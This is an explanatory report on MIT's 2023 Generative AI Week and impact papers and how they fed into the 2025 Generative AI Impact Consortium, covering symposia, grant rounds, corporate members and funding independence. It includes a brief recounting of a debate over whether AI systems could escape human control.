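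Melissa Webster, who teaches communication at MIT's business school, had required students to use AI for some assignments, such as drafting a cover letter, and then to judge the result. Her early impression, according to Summify's *GenAI + Education Reinvent Teaching*, was that strong writers got better text from AI. If that holds generally, AI may widen the gap between students before narrowing it, but an impression from one teacher's classes is weak evidence.

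The health symposium covered both medicine and the environment. Researchers described work on designing molecules and on sensors for human health, then on better climate projections, new materials and more efficient transport. Jinhua Zhao, who founded the MIT Mobility Initiative, spoke on a panel called "AI and Health of the Planet". Traffic congestion illustrates why the organisers combined the two subjects, since it wastes fuel and pollutes the air people breathe.

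The main questions at the creativity symposium were whether people and AI could make better creative decisions together than either could alone, and how to make AI systems understandable and trustworthy. MIT Media Lab's *MIT Generative AI Week* (2023) lists panelists including Caroline Running Wolf and Michael Running Wolf, who both lead Indigenous organisations, alongside an architecture professor and an artist who writes code. Michael Running Wolf grew up on the Northern Cheyenne reservation and works on digitally recording Indigenous languages and traditions, according to Marketplace's *Preserving Indigenous cultures and languages with the help of AI* (2023). His work shows a practical reason to include the "diverse stakeholders" discussed at the symposium. General-purpose AI learns from existing text and sound, and there is little of either in Native languages, which US law banned from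 schools for decades. Nine students also gave short talks, and visitors could try student inventions.

The commerce symposium had the widest range of professions. Economists and management researchers shared the programme with policymakers drafting AI laws, and with venture capitalists and private equity investors looking for an advantage over competitors. Danielle Li, an economist, gave a talk on "Generative AI and Worker Upskilling". The topic was relevant both to investors who buy AI to cut staff and to policymakers who want to protect jobs, because both need to know whether AI replaces workers' skills or helps more workers gain them.

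### The screening of *Another Body*

The first day ended with *Another Body*, a documentary about a college student who discovers deepfake pornography of herself online and looks for answers and justice. A deepfake is a realistic fake image or video of a real person, made with AI. The film had won a Special Jury Award at the South by Southwest festival.

MIT didn't explain the choice, and neither Kornbluth's invitation nor the notice to reporters mentioned the film. The most likely reason is that the film showed a harm AI was already causing, to someone much like many people on campus. The panel afterwards fits this explanation. It included the film's editor, Rabab Haj Yahya; Catherine D'Ignazio, who directs MIT's Data + Feminism Lab; David Goldston, the head of MIT's Washington office; and Ananda Santos Figueiredo, a third-year student.

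A label of the kind Rand and Berinsky's team was studying can stop viewers from believing that a fake event happened, but sexual images of a real person can humiliate her even when everyone knows they are fake. Victims need ways to get the images removed and to hold the people who made them responsible, and those depend on platforms and the law.

### Timing, recordings and results

Most of the impact papers weren't ready by Generative AI Week, so researchers could generally only talk about work in progress. First-round teams had until 15 December to finish theirs, and MIT didn't open the collection until the following March. The labelling brief, dated the week's opening day, was an exception.

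The timing suited the second round better. That call had been open since 24 October, and one-page abstracts were due on 18 December, so researchers who met a possible partner during the week still had more than two weeks to write one. Education and creativity each had a symposium and were also among the subjects Kornbluth and Barnhart most wanted to fund. The week could therefore have helped to recruit applicants, though this overlap doesn't show that it did.

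MIT put many of the recordings on YouTube, and its Shaping the Future of Work Initiative posted Johnson's talk on 20 December. Several speakers recommended actions for companies, teachers or governments, but MIT reported no joint recommendation, policy change or new funding in its recap. The programme consisted of talks, panels and demonstrations, with no session for drafting or voting on proposals, so the event had no obvious way to produce a joint recommendation.

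## How did the papers and the week lead into the 2025 consortium?

MIT launched the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium on 3 February 2025, fourteen months after Generative AI Week. Its six founding members were the chipmaker Analog Devices, Coca-Cola, OpenAI, the Indian conglomerate Tata Group, the South Korean phone company SK Telecom, and TWG Global, which Total Telecom's *SKT joins MIT's GenAI Impact Consortium* describes as a wealth management company. Chandrakasan led the consortium. Vivek Farias, a professor at MIT's business school, and Tim Kraska, a computer scientist, became its faculty directors.

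Dan Huttenlocher framed three questions to guide the work:

- How can people and AI together achieve what neither could alone?
- How do AI systems and human behaviour affect each other, and how can people get the benefits while avoiding the risks?
- How can research across disciplines lead to better and safer AI?

The first question is close to one of the main questions at the 2023 creativity symposium. Many AI researchers ask it, so the similarity is only weak evidence of a link.

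Founding members "drive the strategic direction" of the consortium and fund project ideas from MIT researchers, according to a copy of its home page, *Making MGAIC*. Farias said it made sense for the consortium to be "an open-source initiative", meaning that participants would share their work openly. But MIT's launch announcement did not state a membership fee or any terms for publishing or owning results, so his remark seems to describe an intention rather than a rule.

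### What MIT said about the link

In its launch announcement, MIT (2025) wrote that the consortium was "established through MIT's Generative AI Week and impact papers". This is the most direct evidence of a connection, but the wording is vague. Perhaps the planners took ideas from the papers, or the number of proposals persuaded Kornbluth that a larger programme would attract interest. Or MIT may simply see the three efforts as a series. It didn't identify any paper or talk that prompted the consortium.

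Later accounts add little. *Researchers present bold ideas for AI at MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium*, from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, places the response to the consortium's first call for proposals "in the wake of" the 2023 efforts, which establishes only the order of events. Total Telecom mentioned MIT's 25 papers as background to the consortium, but probably took this from the organisations involved.

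In *Listening*, a September letter to the MIT community, Kornbluth (2023) chose climate change and generative AI as the first two fields in which she wanted people across MIT to work together. She listed six AI activities, including the impact papers, Generative AI Week, a policy white paper for Congress, a working group of industry, policy and academic leaders on AI in the workplace, and a student start-up competition run with the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. She wanted to "help connect related efforts", but didn't mention a consortium.

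AI was therefore a priority for Kornbluth before the first papers were due, and MIT was already working with companies on it. The working group, which MIT's 2025 account left out, brought companies and researchers together to work on a practical problem, so it looks at least as much like the later consortium as the papers do.

In September 2024 Kornbluth cited the papers in an appeal to donors. According to The Tech's *Kornbluth highlights progress made by the Institute in a call for giving*, she wrote that MIT had published 43 papers in the spring and that they had over 100,000 reads. The first number can't be right, because 43 was the number of grants and second-round papers were still coming out in August and September. The mistake could be hers or the newspaper's. The appeal is still the closest thing to a documented step between the papers and the consortium, because Kornbluth was using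 the papers to attract outside money.

On launch day, Kornbluth told the MIT community by email that the consortium would help them investigate "high-risk, high-reward ideas" and work with industry leaders on "real-world challenges". The Tech's *President Kornbluth addresses the Trump administration, generative AI* (2025) quoted the email in an article that also discussed threats to federal research funding. Those threats are unlikely to be why MIT turned to companies, because Donald Trump had taken office only two weeks before the launch and MIT must have needed longer than that to recruit six companies.

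### The people who ran both

Several people who ran the 2023 efforts later ran the consortium. Chandrakasan had helped plan the seed grants. Huttenlocher, who now co-chaired the group of deans overseeing the consortium, had co-chaired the review and award process with Asu Ozdaglar, as Kornbluth wrote when she released the first papers. Farias had co-chaired the commerce symposium. Two other consortium leaders, Kraska and Georgia Perakis, had not led an impact-paper project or chaired a 2023 symposium. Perakis was the business school's interim dean and co-chaired the deans' group with Huttenlocher.

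The consortium's leaders therefore knew the earlier efforts first-hand. But the deans of engineering and computing would have been obvious choices to run any large AI programme at MIT, even without the impact papers. Farias's selection is stronger evidence of a link, because he wasn't a dean and MIT could have chosen many other professors.

The researchers overlapped too. MIT Media Lab's *MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium (MGAIC) Symposium* listed eight faculty speakers ahead of the consortium's first symposium. Five of them had led impact-paper projects: Jacob Andreas, Sara Beery, Yoon Kim, Pattie Maes and Phiala Shanahan. Some overlap was inevitable because the earlier grants had gone to so many of the institute's AI researchers.

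### Three calls for proposals

The consortium also awarded money in much the same way. Researchers in all five schools and the college could apply, and the consortium made many seed grants instead of a few large ones.

| | First round, 2023 | Second round, 2023–24 | Consortium, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 75 | 53 | 180 |
| Seed grants | 27 | 16 | 55 |
| Share of proposals funded | 36% | 30% | 31% |
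| What the grant paid for | A ten-page paper | A ten-page paper | A research project |

The 180 proposals came from nearly 250 faculty members, and founding companies paid for "several more" projects beyond the 55, according to MIT EECS. MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab researchers awarded grants from MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium* gives a lower figure of 36 grants from 180 proposals, or 20%, but it may have counted only one type of grant. The figure of 55 is probably better for the whole programme because it comes with a fuller account of how the consortium divided the awards.

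More than 30 of the winners presented their projects in five-minute talks at a kickoff event on 13 May 2025. Ola Ozernov-Palchik, a brain researcher, proposed improving AI tutors to reduce gaps in reading ability among children up to seventh grade. Norhan Bayomi described a standard way to evaluate and compare cities' climate policies.

The biggest change from 2023 was that winning teams had money to carry out research, rather than having to write ten pages for the public within a few months. This was in one sense a natural next step, because many impact papers were roadmaps for future research. But the earlier programme guaranteed free public access to the results in a single collection, and MIT announced no similar collection for the 2025 projects.

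Companies also gained a say in the research questions. Kornbluth and Barnhart had suggested the topics in 2023, but the consortium planned workshops where companies and professors would identify and rank problems. Alan Lee, the chief technology officer of Analog Devices, said the consortium would get MIT's researchers "involved in addressing problems we care about". By October 2026, MIT was advertising faculty talks on "member-directed projects". It didn't define the term, which presumably means projects whose subject a member company chose or helped to choose.

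Policy advice had a smaller place in the consortium. The 2023 call had named policymakers among its readers, but none of the consortium's three questions mentions government, and the launch announcement focused on educating business leaders and employees. Kraska said leaders faced "hundreds of papers published daily" and needed help telling which developments might change the field. On jobs, he argued that early computers had eliminated work such as manual calculation, but that the people affected had trained for other jobs. That history is reassuring only if AI leaves enough other jobs for people to move into. Among other questions, the 2023 teams had set out to study how likely that was.

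MIT continued its policy work elsewhere. In August 2026, Diehl (2026) reported in *SERC awards third round of seed grants to MIT researchers* that a separate programme on the social and ethical responsibilities of computing had awarded eight new grants, with AI governance among the subjects. That programme had also co-organised a forum on AI, employment and democracy, which Daniel (2026) covered that June in *Exploring the societal impacts of AI*. The consortium collaborated on the forum, and the panelists included Lily Tsai, who had co-led an impact paper on direct democracy.

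Safety, on the other hand, became more visible. No 2023 project title mentioned alignment, but the copy of the consortium's home page lists "safety, and alignment" among its research aims. It also describes a project on making AI systems more transparent and predictable for their users, led by Daron Acemoglu, Andreas and Ozdaglar, who had all led first-round projects. The amount the consortium spends on such work isn't public.

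### Company money and independence

Supporters of the partnership argued that companies had things MIT lacked. Chandrakasan said they would bring "real-world challenges, data, and expertise" from many industries. Farias liked that the research would keep pace with industry's needs. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, called such collaboration "key to ensuring that generative AI evolves in ways that meaningfully benefit society".

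Farias also argued that everyone gains when companies share ideas, because progress on generative AI "is not zero-sum". This is more convincing for general knowledge, such as how to make a model more reliable, than for a discovery that one company could turn into a product before its rivals. SK Telecom's Suk-geun Chung said joining would help the company "enhance its AI competitiveness", and a Tata executive wanted faster adoption of AI within the group. These aims don't conflict with the public interest, but they give a company little reason to share its best results.

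When companies that sell or use AI help to decide what researchers study, they put the research's independence at risk. Even if the researchers are scrupulous, their projects could leave out awkward questions, such as whether a company should use AI for a particular job at all. OpenAI also supports MIT through NextGenAI, a $50 million programme of research grants, computing and access to its models, which it launched in March 2025 with 15 partner institutions, including MIT, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

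The Tech's launch-day interview with Kornbluth included no criticism of company funding, but it covered so many other topics that this is weak evidence of campus opinion. The best reply to concerns about that funding is that companies directly funded only a few projects beyond the 55 seed grants. However, MIT didn't explain who paid for those 55, and Chandrakasan thanked the founding members for support that "helped bring this endeavor to life", so company money may have covered some of them too.

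The 2023 programme also had company ties, such as Microsoft's part in the Copilot study, but that was one team's arrangement. The consortium gives companies a formal role in the whole programme.

### From an impact paper to a consortium grant

One project continued from the impact papers into the consortium. Joseph Paradiso and Eran Egozy won a second-round grant for a paper on AI in live music, which they published with Lancelot Blanchard and Perry Naseck in September 2024 as "Developing Symbiotic Virtuosity". The MIT Office of Graduate Education's *A model of virtuosity* describes the idea as a person and a computer improvising together in real time, learning from each duet, and making new music good enough to perform for an audience. The team was building a model that could play in the style of the keyboardist Jordan Rudess.

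In 2025 the consortium gave a seed grant to "Developing jam_bots", a project to build AI agents that improvise with musicians. The team included all four people who wrote the impact paper, as well as Anna Huang, who presented the work with Paradiso at the May kickoff. MIT Media Lab lists the impact paper and a 2025 conference paper on the jam_bot system under the same project. An MIT graduate demonstrated jam_bot at the 2026 forum on AI and society, and MIT Media Lab announced a performance with Rudess and the MIT Chamber Chorus for 3 October 2026.

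The other cases are less direct. The Media Lab named four of its consortium grants, and every one included somebody who had led an impact-paper project:

- Cynthia Breazeal and Eric Klopfer had worked on a paper about AI in schools. They now proposed an AI calculus tutor for underserved students, based on an existing MIT tutoring system.
- Pattie Maes had led a project on supporting older people. Her new one, with Manuel Cherep, examined how the choices of AI agents differ from human choices.
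- Wojciech Matusik had led a project on language models in design and manufacturing. He joined Paul Liang on touch sensors for robots, which grew out of a sensing glove.
- Paradiso and Egozy continued with music.

Only the music project clearly carried an idea from an impact paper into a consortium grant, though the calculus tutor stayed in the same field. The researchers on the other two projects had moved on to new subjects. Four grants from one laboratory can't show how common either pattern was among all 55.

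### Members and events up to late 2026

InterSystems (2025), a company whose technology manages more than a billion health records, announced on 30 April that it had become the seventh founding member and the first focused on health care. The management consultancy McKinsey, which is paid to help organisations benefit from generative AI, joined as a consulting adviser. It said nearly 80% of organisations were using the technology but most had yet to benefit from it at scale.

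The consortium held its first symposium on 17 September 2025 in Kresge Auditorium, where Generative AI Week had opened. MIT News reused its 2023 headline, "What does the future hold for generative AI?" Chandrakasan, by then provost, opened the day. The keynote speakers were Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, whereas those in 2023 had been a retired professor and an artist. Brady described using generative AI to direct robots around warehouses.

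Like Brooks two years earlier, LeCun doubted that larger language models would bring the most important advances. He favoured "world models", which learn by seeing and interacting with their surroundings, as infants do. He said a four-year-old has taken in as much data through sight as the largest language model has in training. He thought a robot with such a model could complete a new task without being trained for it.

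LeCun wasn't worried about robots escaping human control. He argued that societies have long used rules to keep people's behaviour in line with the common good, and that engineers could build guardrails that an AI system would be unable to escape "by construction". The comparison is awkward, because people often break laws. A built-in guardrail also works only if engineers specify the right limits and the system obeys them. At the 2023 symposium, Max Tegmark had treated this as the problem to solve, while LeCun spoke as if the design would solve it.

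MIT scheduled the second symposium for 29 October 2026, again in Kresge. Chandrakasan was to review the consortium's first year and set out plans for the second. The programme also included a talk by Acemoglu on the future of work, a conversation between Kornbluth and the online educator Sal Khan, and a panel of venture capitalists. Kraska, still a faculty co-lead, was to discuss the future of software with speakers from Amazon's cloud business and InterSystems.

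MIT said it wouldn't stream or record the event, "to maintain privacy and foster candid discussion". Executives may well speak more freely in a closed room. In 2023, though, MIT had put many of the week's talks on YouTube.
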